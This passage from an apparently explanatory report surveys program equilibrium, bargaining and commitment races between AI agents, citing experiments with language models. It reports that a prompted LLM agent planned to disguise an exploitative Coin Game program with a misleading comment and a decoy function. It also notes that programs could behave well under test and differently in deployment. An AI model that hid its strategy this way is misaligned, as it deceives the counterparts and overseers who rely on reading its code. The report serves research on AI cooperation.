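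The same applies if B can't read A's program but can test it. A's program could behave well on every test and differently in the real negotiation, so testing deters cheating only if the program can't tell a test from the negotiation.

### Seeing only how similar the other agent is

An agent may know that the other agent resembles it without knowing the details of the other's code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein et al., 2022) models this by showing each program a single number that measures how different the two programs are.

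In their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating gives the other player 3 and defecting gives yourself 1. Mutual cooperation therefore gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and defecting against a cooperator gives the defector 4. Each player submits a threshold for its program. The program receives the gap between the two thresholds plus noise, a random number between 0 and 1 drawn separately for each program, and cooperates if the total is no greater than its own threshold.

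If both players submit a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and the noise never exceeds 1, so both always cooperate. Suppose one player lowers its threshold to 0.9:

1. The gap is now 0.1. The player's own program cooperates only if its noise is at most 0.8, so it defects 20% of the time.
2. The other program cooperates if its noise is at most 0.9, so it defects 10% of the time.
3. The player gains 0.2 × 1 from its own defections and loses 0.1 × 3 from the other's. Its payoff falls from 3 to 2.9.

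So with these payoffs, lowering the threshold doesn't benefit the player, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. But with the payoffs from the report's earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, where exploiting a cooperator yields 5, the same change would raise the player's payoff to 3.08. Similarity supports cooperation only if the measure reacts sharply enough to outweigh the temptation to defect.

Any shared threshold above 0 and up to 1 is also an equilibrium in this example, so two players that both chose 0.5 would be stuck cooperating half the time. Two players that never cooperate are in equilibrium as well.

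Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a folk theorem. With a suitable measure of difference, a single number can support any agreement that gives both players more than their security levels, just as full access to the code can. The proof uses a measure that equals 0 if both players submit the agreed programs and 1 otherwise, and the programs punish each other if they receive a 1. This works like the exact-copy trick, except that the comparison happens outside the programs. Whoever designs the measure can therefore choose the agreement, including a very lopsided one.

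More natural measures rule out lopsided agreements in some games. Suppose the game is symmetric, and each player's action adds a fixed amount to each payoff, whatever the other does. Suppose also that the measure is symmetric between the players, is lowest for exact copies, and doesn't reveal much about very different programs. Then the players get equal payoffs in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for both. If one player got less, it could do better by submitting a copy of the other's program. This argument doesn't help A and B divide their computing time, because their positions differ and B can't get A's payoff by copying A's program.

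Neural networks can learn to cooperate in this way, but they need preliminary training. Oesterheld and colleagues trained pairs of networks on a more complicated Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual cooperation gave each network −1 and mutual defection gave each −5. When the networks simply took turns learning the best response to each other, all 26 runs ended at or near mutual defection. In another 28 runs, each network first trained against copies of itself and against random networks, and learned to cooperate with the copies and defect against the others. After this stage the networks cooperated almost fully. They then trained against each other, and in 26 of the 28 runs they settled into partial cooperation. The average payoff over all 28 runs was about −2.77.

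### Acting on a belief about the other program

Duclaux and colleagues give each program a belief about its opponent, in the form of a probability for every program on a known list. The actual opponent and the programs most like it get the highest probabilities. A program cooperates if the total probability of the programs it would cooperate with is at least *α*, where *α* measures the program's caution.

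For example, suppose DupocBot assigns a 50% probability to its opponent being another DupocBot, 20% to an unconditional cooperator and 30% to an unconditional defector. It would cooperate with the first two, which have a combined probability of 70%, so it cooperates if *α* is 0.6 and defects if *α* is 0.8. Other programs can now exploit DupocBot, because it may assign more probability to cooperative programs when its actual opponent defects.

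They tested how strongly cooperation depends on transparency using eight programs: the unconditional cooperator, the unconditional defector, DupocBot, CupodBot, and four that simulate their opponent against some other program. Each program got 2 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, 3 for exploiting a cooperator, and −1 for being exploited. They measured transparency as the average share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes, from 0 (the signal reveals nothing) to 1 (it identifies the opponent). One type of signal made it hard to distinguish programs that act alike, and another made it hard to distinguish programs with similar code.

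They raised transparency in steps of 0.01 and calculated all the equilibria at each step. They also simulated populations with random starting mixtures of the eight programs, in which programs that earned more than average became more common. The table shows the lowest transparency at which full cooperation was an equilibrium:

| Caution (*α*) | Signal based on behavior | Signal based on code |
|---|---|---|
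| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The change at each threshold was abrupt. With a caution of 0.8 and a signal based on behavior, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium and every simulated population reached it. Below the thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, apart from three narrow ranges where they cycled endlessly and both sides cooperated about 20% of the time. Mutual defection remained an equilibrium at every level of transparency, so cooperation prevailed because the simulated competition selected it.

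These thresholds are neat partly because the table is based on the assumption that the programs fail to find certain proofs. Whether they find them depends on the unsolved problem about proof lengths described earlier, and this affects some of the matches between programs. If they do find the proofs, populations still cooperate at high transparency, but at the higher levels of caution they also cooperate in isolated ranges of low transparency and not in between.

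The short list of programs matters more for bargaining. Every player had to choose one of the eight, so nobody could write a ninth program that looked like DupocBot but defected. At full transparency, Duclaux and colleagues added two "troll" programs. One cooperates with everyone except DupocBot, and the other with everyone except CupodBot. The share of populations that reached full cooperation fell only from 100% to 97.5%. A harder test would let a designer write any program, knowing which ones the signal can't distinguish.

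### Facts that aren't in the code

As noted earlier, A could invent an outside option worth 60 without its code exposing the lie. Suppose B thinks there is an even chance that the option is real. Under Nash's rule, they should split the units 80/20 if it is and 50/50 if it isn't.

The programs could discourage lying by making it risky for A to claim the option. Whenever A claims it, they could agree on 80/20 with probability *q* and otherwise let the talks fail. If A doesn't have the option, it gets 50 by admitting this and can expect 80*q* by lying, so it has no reason to lie if *q* is at most 5/8. But then the talks fail at least three eighths of the time when A really has the option, and each agent loses 20 units when they do. The programs could avoid failures by splitting the units 60/40 whatever A claims, but B would then give up 10 units because of an option that may not exist.

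In 2013 the economist Françoise Forges extended the folk theorem for conditional commitments to agents with private information. Roughly, an agreement must give each agent at least what it could secure alone, given its private information, and no agent may gain by lying about that information. An agreement to split the units 80/20 or 50/50 depending on the agents' true information violates the second condition.

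The problem would disappear if A could prove its claim, for example by showing B a signed offer from the supplier. The agents could then agree on 80/20 with proof and 50/50 without it. If A showed nothing, B could infer that A had no offer. But A might want to keep a real offer secret. If B learned who the supplier was, it might persuade the supplier to withdraw, and A's security level would fall from 60 to 0.

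In *Commitment games with conditional information disclosure* (2022), Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton study programs that solve this by making disclosure conditional. A's program could reveal the offer only if B's program will respond by agreeing to 80/20 and leaving the supplier alone. They prove a folk theorem for such programs that doesn't need the condition about lying, because the programs exchange verified facts instead of claims. The theorem shows when agents can reach outcomes that are efficient ex post, without relying on failed talks as a deterrent.

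This gives readable code a new use, since A can check what B will do with a secret before revealing it. But it works only for facts an agent can prove. A signed offer is easy to verify, but A may be unable to prove how badly it needs the computing time if that need depends on events only A observed.

### Can language models read strategic code?

Proof-based programs need exact code, and simulation needs a copy that runs. A language model can instead read a program and guess what it will do. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* tests this with 239 programs that people wrote for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The model must predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To stop models from relying on names such as "Tit for Tat", some versions of the test hide strategy names or replace every name in the code with a random string.

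| Model | Original code | Strategy names hidden | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The last three models reasoned step by step before answering, which helped a lot. Mistral Small, for instance, scored 40.2% on the original code when it answered immediately and 79.7% when it reasoned first. The models were worse at judging programs that use randomness.

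Scrambling the names made little difference to the best models, so they were evidently following the logic of the code. These models are from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better. But the question was fairly easy, because it had a yes-or-no answer about one very simple opponent, and nobody had written the programs to mislead a reader. A bargainer has to know how a program would respond to many possible demands, and the program's author may want the bargainer to get this wrong.

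### Programs written by language models

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* also had agents based on the model Kimi-K2 write programs to play each other. In each of ten stages, both agents wrote programs, which then played ten rounds of a game. The agents could study the opponent's previous program before writing, and their programs could read the opponent's current code while playing. The games were the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, players move around a grid and get 1 point for any coin they pick up, but if the coin is the opponent's color, the opponent loses 2 points.

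The prompts told some agents simply to maximize their score, some to do so cooperatively and without deception, and some to consider misleading their opponents. All three types generally did best against cooperative agents, which the others exploited moderately. The deceptive agents attempted exploitation most often but didn't score much more than their opponents.

One deceptive agent noticed that its opponent in the Coin Game always followed the same simple rule. It planned a program that would predict the opponent's next move and choose the best reply, and it planned to hide this with a misleading comment and a decoy function that looked like an ordinary strategy. The finished program does predict the opponent's moves, but it contains neither the decoy nor the comment, so a careful reader could have seen what it was doing. According to the deceptive agent's analysis, the opponent's program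 checked only whether its rival's code accounted for the grid's wraparound edges, which revealed nothing about the rival's strategy.

In a simulation of long-run competition, agents that maximized their score took over in the Coin Game, while in the Prisoner's Dilemma a population could settle on either cooperative or deceptive agents. This is some evidence that cooperative agents can survive among exploiters, but it isn't good evidence that reading code protects them. The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and then relied more on the history of moves. With ten rounds, a program can reward and punish its opponent without reading any code.

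### Crude checks of the code

People have also held tournaments for programs that can read each other's code, including one on LessWrong in 2013. Word searches of an opponent's code are easy to fool, as in the early tournament that Oesterheld recalled.

Three of the eight programs that Duclaux and colleagues used come from the 2013 tournament. As a shortcut, these three simulate how the opponent treats some third program instead of looking at the opponent's text. One of them defects against any program that would cooperate with an unconditional defector, and cooperates with all others. This lets it exploit unconditional cooperators, but it also cooperates with unconditional defectors, because they don't cooperate with each other, and defects against its own copies, because they cooperate with unconditional defectors. In the simulations at full transparency, none of the three survived in any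 of 1,000 populations.

Language models can write text checks that appear to work better. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* describes asking DeepSeek-V3 for programs that cooperate with similar programs, using tools such as keyword searches. Two agents wrote their programs separately, and the programs then played 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Over ten such matches, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of moves. If both had cooperated in the previous round, a program cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. But the prompt had suggested cooperating at first and falling back on tit for tat, which could produce the same pattern without any useful comparison of code. The programs also never faced an opponent designed to fool them.

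A more recent experiment shows that a claim of similarity could easily fool some models. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine language models how similar they were to the other player in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, on a scale from 0% to 100%, but showed them no code. Without a score, every model except the oldest, GPT-4o, almost always defected. Six of the nine switched from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating once the score reached somewhere between 60% and 80%. Many of them treated the score as the chance that the other player would make the same choice. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% but not at all at 100%.

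Kundu and colleagues then told five of the models where the score supposedly came from. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at high scores even when told that the scores came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognized such scores as meaningless, but at a score of 100% one still cooperated about a quarter of the time and the other about two thirds.

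The models also overestimated how similar they were. On a set of very hard exam questions, their answers differed so much that similarity scores based on those answers led them to defect almost every time, for an average payoff of 1.02, where full cooperation gives 2. When each model instead read the other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity itself, the average rose to 1.62. Overestimating similarity raised their payoffs and does no harm if everyone makes the same mistake, but a defector that could present itself as similar would benefit from it.

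### From cooperation to high-stakes bargaining

Nearly all of these tests are about whether agents cooperate, not how they divide the gains. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, go furthest in removing conflict. They had o4-mini read one player's program and write the best response to it, then revise that response using the scores and any error messages. The two players took turns responding. In three simple games both players always got the same payoff, so they only had to find the best pair of actions. In one, the best pair gave each player 11, while changing either action alone could mean a loss of 30 for each.

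The programs quickly found the best outcome in all three games. They did less well in a game where two players have to meet on a grid to collect food. Some attempts came close to the best possible score, but the average kept fluctuating, and some programs crashed. So o4-mini sometimes struggled to coordinate even when the players' interests were identical. Because the experiment involved no conflict of interest, it can't show what a model would do after reading a program that demands 80 of 100 units.

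The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game involve conflict, but both games are symmetric, so equal treatment is an obvious solution. Kundu and colleagues also tried Chicken, which is a real bargaining problem, and found that similarity scores affected the models mainly when the scores were low. (Tests of current models' bargaining advice, covered later, bear more directly on who gets what.) In all these experiments the researchers ran the programs themselves, so the agents had no reason to doubt that they were reading the right code. The agents also played for points, and most could revise their programs after a bad result.

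Mistakes matter much more when the disagreement point is terrible. Suppose two drivers in Chicken have agreed that both will swerve, which is worth −0.5 to each, while a crash is worth −10 to each. Each driver's program dares if it concludes that the other driver is cheating. If misreadings make both programs dare one time in eight, each driver can expect 7/8 × (−0.5) + 1/8 × (−10), or about −1.69. A driver who ignored the other's code and always swerved would never get less than −1.

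## Why reading code does not settle who gets what

Even if A and B read each other's code perfectly, they still have to decide how to divide the 100 units of computing time. Under the folk theorem, if A can get 60 units elsewhere, suitable programs can enforce any division from 60/40 to 100/0. Of these, A prefers 100/0 and B prefers 60/40.

Anthony DiGiovanni, who studies conflict between AI systems, points out in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that greater ability doesn't obviously help an agent solve a bargaining problem. The obstacle is the other agent, which may be just as able.

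### Who responds to whom

Suppose B's program reads A's program and chooses the response that gets B the most. A should then submit a program that always demands 95, because B's program will take the remaining 5 units over nothing. If A's program is the one that responds this way, B should submit a program that always demands 39. A's program will accept the remaining 61, since walking away is worth only 60 to A.

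| | B demands 39 regardless | B takes what A leaves |
|---|---|---|
| A demands 95 regardless | 60, 0 | 95, 5 |
| A takes what B leaves | 61, 39 | Neither makes a demand |

Each side wants the other's program to respond to its own, without having to respond itself. If neither responds, the talks fail, just as two drivers crash in Chicken when neither swerves.

Programs that adjust their demands after reading the opponent's code still don't settle who gets what. A's program could demand 95 from programs that would give way and 61 from programs that wouldn't, but then B should submit a program that wouldn't. B's program could also adjust its demands in this way, and each side would want the other's program to be the one that adapts.

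The reference page *Ultimatum game* describes the same difficulty in a game where one player proposes how to divide $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. It reports that nobody has derived a solution from first principles.

### Refusing unfair demands some of the time

The page describes an informal proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky in which the responder accepts any offer it considers fair and refuses unfair offers just often enough to make them unprofitable.

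Suppose neither agent has an outside option, B thinks 50/50 is fair, and A demands 60. If B always accepted, A would gain 10 by being unfair. If B always refused, two agents with almost the same idea of fairness (50 and 49.9, say) would end up with nothing. So B accepts with a probability just under 5/6. A can then expect slightly less than 50 (5/6 × 60), so it would have done better to ask for 50. B can expect about 33.3 (5/6 × 40).

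More generally, let *x* be A's demand, *f* the share B thinks is fair for A, and *d* what A gets if the talks fail. B accepts with a probability just under

(*f* − *d*) / (*x* − *d*).

So the better A's outside option is, the more often B must refuse an unfair demand to deter it. If B thinks A should get 80 and A demands 90, B must accept less than 8/9 of the time when *d* is 0, and less than 2/3 of the time when *d* is 60. If B thinks 50/50 is fair but A can get 60 elsewhere, B can't hold A to 50, because A gets 60 even if B refuses every time.

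Mikhail Samin extends the rule to Chicken in *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* (2024). With the payoffs used earlier, tossing a coin is worth −0.5 to each driver. Against a program that always dares, a driver following the rule swerves just under 95% of the time, so the daring driver gets slightly less than −0.5 on average. The driver following the rule expects about −1.45, compared with −1 from always swerving. It accepts this loss so that nobody has a reason to submit such a program.

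A reader of Samin's post suggested a neater rule, accepting an offer with a probability equal to the share offered. This also makes an even split the best offer, but it wastes much more because more offers are rejected. An offer of 40 units out of 100 is accepted 40% of the time instead of 83%, and an offer of 10 is accepted 10% of the time instead of 55%.

People do something similar without calculating. In one set of results on the *Ultimatum game* page, people accepted an offer of $5 out of $10 in 96% of cases, $4 in 79%, $3 in 45% and $2 in 27%. A proposer facing them could expect to earn $4.80 by offering $5, $4.74 by offering $4, $3.15 by offering $3 and $2.16 by offering $2, so the even split was best by six cents. People also accept $2 far more often if they know that the rules stopped the proposer from offering more, which suggests that they are reacting to the proposer's choice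 as well as to the amount.

The rule assumes that a refusal ends the talks. If it doesn't, A can demand 90, which B accepts almost five times in nine, and propose 50/50 whenever B refuses. A then averages about 72. Samin suggests that B should reject every early offer, explain its policy, and randomize only whether to accept the final offer. But a party sometimes has a good reason to improve its offer, such as discovering that its outside option was worse than it thought, and this can be hard to tell from haggling. Readable code might help, since B could check whether A's program has another offer ready.

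### When the two sides disagree about fairness

The rule specifies how B can defend an idea of fairness, but it doesn't supply one. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) notes that cooperation can fail even if everyone's payoffs are completely transparent, because one side may think Nash's solution is fair while the other prefers the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. In the computing example without an outside option, Nash's solution gives 50/50 and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives 66.7/33.3.

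Suppose A honestly believes a 66.7/33.3 split is fair, and B honestly believes in 50/50. If A makes the offer, it demands 66.7. B thinks A should get 50, so B accepts with a probability just under 50/66.7, or 75%. On average, A gets about 50 units and B about 25, and the talks fail about a quarter of the time. If B makes the offer, it demands 50. A thinks B should get 33.3, so A accepts about two thirds of the time, and each gets about 33.3 on average.

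In the first case, B bears most of the loss. A would have got 50 by adopting B's idea of fairness, so it loses almost nothing by keeping its own, while B gets half of what it thinks it deserves. The rule removes A's reason to exaggerate but gives it hardly any reason to reconsider. B could give A more reason by refusing more often, but B would then lose even more.

Stastny and colleagues found the same problem with trained agents. In one of their games, the players get nothing unless they pick the same option. One option pays 4 to the first player and 1 to the second, and the other pays 2 to each. The first option has the higher total and the second has the higher minimum, while under Nash's rule the players would toss a coin between them. Separately trained agents that had learned the same idea of fairness did slightly worse together than agents trained as a pair. Those that had learned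 different ideas of fairness did much worse.

Stastny and colleagues then built agents that accept several rules and switch when they notice that the other side is following a different one. These agents failed to coordinate only when no rule was acceptable to both. But a flexible agent that met an inflexible one always ended up following the inflexible agent's rule. This gives designers a reason to make their agents inflexible, so the problem of who responds to whom returns.

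### Stepping down together

In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (2013), Yudkowsky described a way to disagree without risking a refusal. The principle is to accept a bargain you consider unfair only if the other side also does worse than it would under the bargain you consider fair.

In his example, you and another agent play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays each of you 12 in total if you both always cooperate and 8 if you both always defect. You think 12 each is fair, but the other agent thinks you should get 11 and it should get 13. If you accept its split, you reward it for its view of fairness. But you can safely accept 10 for yourself and 11 for the other agent, because it would have got 12 by agreeing with you. It can safely accept this too, because you would have got 11 by agreeing with it.

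In practice, each side makes a list of outcomes that starts with the one it considers fair. Each later outcome is worse for both sides, and increasingly unfair to the side making the list. The two sides move down their lists until they find an outcome that both accept. *Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 post that formalizes the idea, includes an example in which a player insists that for every unit it falls short of its fair share, the other player must fall short by at least a tenth of a unit. Applied to A and B, this gives two conditions:

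- A accepts an outcome only if B gets no more than 33.3 minus a tenth of A's shortfall from 66.7.
- B accepts an outcome only if A gets no more than 50 minus a tenth of B's shortfall from 50.

The best outcome that satisfies both conditions gives A 48.1 units and B 31.5, and leaves about 20 units unused. The talks never fail, B does better than the 25 it could expect from refusing A's demand a quarter of the time, and A does slightly worse.

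This outcome wastes 20 units, but according to the *Ultimatum game* page, Stuart Armstrong had proved that no bargaining solution can always be efficient and also give nobody a reason to lie about what they want. In the comments on Yudkowsky's post, Armstrong proposed wasting less by giving A what B thinks A deserves and giving B what A thinks B deserves. A would get 50 and B would get 33.3, which is better for both.

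An agent then loses nothing by exaggerating what it considers fair. If A announced that only 90/10 was fair, it would still get 50, while B would drop to 10. A commenter pointed out that each side can therefore punish the other without losing anything itself, so even a little spite would ruin the arrangement. Under the one-tenth rule, the same announcement would cut A's own share from 48.1 to 45.6. Yudkowsky added that some agents may accept less than a fair share, so the penalty has to be steep enough that exaggerating in the hope of meeting one isn't worthwhile.

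DiGiovanni accepts that stepping down works if both sides have agreed to it, but doubts that they would always agree. A might be confident that B will give way without it. If A agrees to step down, B knows that a clash will be less damaging, and so might demand more. A may therefore prefer to refuse. B could promise not to raise its demand if A takes part, but to verify this, A would have to work out what B would have demanded if A had refused. DiGiovanni expects this to be harder than checking an ordinary commitment.

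### Would capable agents agree on what is fair?

These difficulties would mostly disappear if capable agents all arrived at the same idea of fairness. Yudkowsky thinks incentives push them that way. If everyone else refuses unfair offers at the right rate, you can't gain by overestimating or underestimating your fair share, so everyone has a reason to aim for the division that others consider fair. He is also encouraged that agents that understand each other's code can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and thinks perhaps they can find something equally stable in bargaining. Samin similarly expects capable agents to see that threats would earn them less than fair deals, and therefore not to make threats.

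DiGiovanni rejects the comparison with the Prisoner's Dilemma because both sides there already agree on the outcome they want to reach. He also thinks the argument from incentives assumes too much about the other side, since B's policy of refusing unfair demands deters A only if A chooses its demand in response to that policy. But B deliberately didn't choose its own policy in response to A's, to avoid being exploited. A may have reasoned the same way and settled on a high demand, hoping that most agents would give in.

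DiGiovanni argues that B can regard its choice as settling A's choice too, as exact copies can, only if the two share a whole decision procedure, which includes much more than a decision theory. Two agents could both aim to be updateless and still model the bargain differently, pay attention to different evidence, or take different shortcuts when the exact calculation is too long. Competition may not select a single best procedure either, because how well a way of bargaining works depends on who you bargain with. An agent that has mostly met opponents who give in easily may learn to demand more than one that has mostly met stubborn opponents.

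A commenter objected that agents don't need to be linked in this way to avoid excessive demands. A might read in B's code that B won't accept such a demand, or know from experience that most agents accept only roughly fair deals. DiGiovanni answered that B might equally read in A's code that A won't accept less, and that an agent might also expect to meet some opponents committed to high demands, which makes it risky to insist on fairness against everyone.

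Samin proposes treating rigid opponents like any others. If a program always demands 90, B should refuse as often as it would if anyone else demanded 90, so that nobody gains by writing such a program. Readers asked whether B should also refuse to get out of the way of a rolling boulder. Samin says no, provided that nobody sent the boulder to influence B. This seems right, but it means B has to know why its opponent is rigid. B can learn what a program does by reading its source code, but often can't tell whether somebody designed it to extract concessions.

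Neither side of this debate expects constant fighting. DiGiovanni thinks capable agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, partly because a wider range of agents will accept fair demands than unfair ones. He objects that others are too confident. The argument from incentives seems better at explaining why a shared idea of fairness would last than how agents would come to share one.

How much agents lose by disagreeing depends on how far apart they are. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) describes two agents who each want 51% of a pie and punish each other slightly for falling short. Each ends up with 47%, so the loss is small. The post's author, Samin, later found a possibly fatal flaw in its wider argument, but still thinks the method keeps small overlaps between claims from becoming large losses. However, one of Samin's readers worried that in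 complicated negotiations, ideas of fairness could be so far apart that random refusals would be almost as bad as never giving in. Agents could prevent this by moving toward each other's ideas, but that might make them exploitable again. Samin would not move toward anything asymmetric when dealing with a truly alien agent, which is little help to A and B, whose positions are asymmetric to begin with.

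Evidence on convergence from language models is mixed. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* tested 25 models on 38 games. When models from different developers bargained, they mostly demanded between 32% and 51% of the total, so two demands would rarely have added up to more than the total. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, and the best predictor was the model's developer. Cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over successive small OpenAI models and rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over successive Google models. These models are older than today's best, but they got more capable without becoming more alike in how often they cooperated.

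### Symmetry and focal points

Agents might also coordinate without any theory of fairness. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people often make the same choice by picking an option that stands out, which he called a focal point. For example, if two people will win a prize only if they name the same number from 1 to 100, they often pick 1, 50 or 100.

In a symmetric bargain, equal treatment stands out. The players don't need a veil of ignorance, because swapping their positions would change nothing. Stastny and colleagues point out that if the players in such a bargain can hold a lottery, every impartial rule (one that ignores which player is which) recommends the same fair lottery among the efficient outcomes.

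Impartiality still rules out some demands in asymmetric games. Suppose one equilibrium gives the players 15 and 10, and another gives them 1 and 11. The second player prefers the second equilibrium, but no impartial rule would select it. But when A has its outside option, the impartial rules covered earlier allow any split from 60/40 to 100/0.

Treutlein suggests that bargaining solutions can be focal points for agents that can't communicate, and thinks Nash's is a good candidate. But he leaves open which disagreement point to use. It could be what the parties would do if each pursued its own interests, or the threats they would choose to improve their bargaining positions. With threats, Nash's solution can leave a party worse off than in an equilibrium with no bargain. A and B could also both accept Nash's solution and still make incompatible demands. If A counts its outside option but B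 thinks it shouldn't count, A demands 80 and B demands 50, which adds up to 130.

AI systems may not find the same things salient as people do, or as each other. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 models to choose the same answer as an unseen partner, using two sets of questions that researchers had previously put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The main group of models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where the obvious answer often depended on culture. Models coordinated better with others from the same family. More reasoning didn't help the two models tested for this, and sometimes made them worse. One of them often produced an elaborate argument and then picked the first option on a randomly ordered list. If this holds for stronger models, agents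 won't find a common focal point just by reasoning more.

Aharon and colleagues also tested a game with a conflict of interest. Two players sit at different places on a board with several disks, and each privately assigns every disk to one of them. If they agree on a disk, the player it was assigned to gets its value. Otherwise both lose 20% of that value. With *k* disks, there are 2<sup>*k*</sup> equilibria, one for each way of dividing the disks. The larger of two OpenAI models, matched against choices that students had made earlier, did about as well as a simple program that gives each disk to the nearer player. The model averaged 28.5 points, or 27.3 when a prompt told it to be greedy.

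Distance works as a focal point here because both players can see it and neither has much reason to dispute it. It also uses the players' positions to divide the disks, whereas the veil hides them. A's outside option and B's limit of 50 useful units distinguish the two agents. Both can see these facts in principle, but they disagree about how much each fact should count.

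## Commitment races

A and B could argue for a long time about how much A's outside option should count. Either could end the argument by making itself unable to accept less than it wants. If A can't settle for less than 80 units and B knows this, B has to choose between 20 units and nothing. This only works if B hasn't already done the same, so both agents have a reason to hurry. The result is a commitment race, in which each agent gains by committing before it learns what the other has committed to.

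### How tying your own hands can help

The idea is much older than the worry about AI. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), later a chapter of *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), describes a buyer who values a house at $20,000 and a seller who knows this. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost him $22,000, so he would rather walk away. If the seller prefers $16,000 to no sale, the buyer only has to show the seller the bet to get that price.

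The seller's only way out is to ask the third party to cancel the bet for a small fee, and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. A program that nobody can replace is a stronger commitment than the bet, because there is no third party to approach.

Schelling then imagines a culture in which saying "cross my heart" makes an offer absolutely binding. Whoever makes the first offer wins. But if the parties bargain by letter and an offer binds its author when signed, the buyer may sign for $16,000 and the seller for $19,000 before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale. Schelling notes that it can help to be unable to receive mail, as long as the other side knows this, because their letter then can't deter you from signing your own.

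Later economists worked out when rational bargainers would deadlock like this. In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, each side makes a demand and then privately learns how much it would lose by backing down. According to Dutta's *Bargaining with Uncertain Commitment* (2011), Crawford showed that if large losses are unlikely, every equilibrium involves some chance of disagreement. This is a little surprising, since being able to back down easily ought to help the sides agree, but presumably it also tempts each side to demand a lot, because the other would probably lose little by giving way.

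Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen reached a similar conclusion in 2008 with commitments that sometimes fail. In a simplified version of their model, two parties who can each use all 100 units may try to commit to demanding everything, and each attempt works half the time. If one party is committed and the other isn't, the committed party gets everything. If neither is, they split the units equally, and if both are, they get nothing. The party in each row can expect:

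| | Other tries to commit | Other doesn't try |
|---|---|---|
| Try to commit | 37.5 | 75 |
| Don't try | 25 | 50 |

Trying to commit is better whatever the other party does, so both try, and the talks fail a quarter of the time. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which trying to commit is defecting. In general, if attempts succeed with probability *q*, the talks fail with probability *q*². If attempts never fail, either one party takes everything or there is a high probability of conflict. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* points out that the 2008 result assumes the parties can try to commit only before the talks begin.

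Models with other assumptions predict less conflict, but they differ on who gets what. Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* finds that bargainers who know each other well agree at once. If conceding carries a very large penalty, they reach the Kalai solution, which keeps the parties' gains in a fixed proportion. Tatur's *Bargaining with Weak Precommitments* finds that as both sides' power to commit shrinks toward zero, the outcome approaches a generalized form of Nash's solution. So two agents who each predict the result of a struggle over commitments could expect different divisions if they have different views about how commitments work.

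People seem to handle binding commitments better than the theory predicts. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining*, Chlaß and Miettinen (2025) had pairs divide 12 euros. If a pair failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder got nothing. In one version, the responder could first make a binding commitment to reject anything below a chosen amount. A selfish responder should have insisted on 10 euros, but responders mostly committed to about half. When both sides could commit at once, they again settled around an even split, and in late rounds they wasted almost nothing. Without commitments, pairs kept losing money to rejected offers.

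This is encouraging, but these people shared a very obvious idea of what to ask for, which A and B lack. The people seem to have ignored the proposer's outside option of 2 euros, which would have made the split 7 to 5 under Nash's rule.

### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues that advanced AI systems could get into these races with much more at stake. His argument is about agents he calls consequentialists, in a narrow sense. They choose actions only for their expected consequences and don't care how their options came about. If somebody has created a bad situation on purpose to extract a concession, a consequentialist treats this like any other bad situation. The argument has five steps:

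1. Consequentialists are bullies. They make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in and not retaliate.
2. They are also cowards. They give in to credible threats, unless they would lose more by getting a reputation for giving in.
3. So a consequentialist that commits first can largely control what later ones do.
4. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns about the others' commitments, which means before it has finished thinking.
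5. Commitments that agents make in ignorance of each other can clash, and by then nobody can withdraw them.

The second step needs the exception for reputation because, as Kokotajlo says, even a consequentialist child won't hand over its lunch money if doing so will invite more bullying. But reputation may matter little if the stakes are very high or the agents will never meet again.

Kokotajlo argues that who commits first depends on each agent's subjective timeline, the order in which it learns about the others, rather than on clock time. Each agent gives way to whatever commitments it has learned about by the time it chooses. Suppose A commits on Monday to demanding 80 units, and on Friday B, which has never heard of A, commits to demanding 50. Committing four days earlier doesn't help A, because B couldn't respond to a commitment it didn't know about. If A instead predicts on Monday what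 B will do on Friday, and decides to settle for the remaining 50, then B went first in the sense that matters, although it acted four days later.

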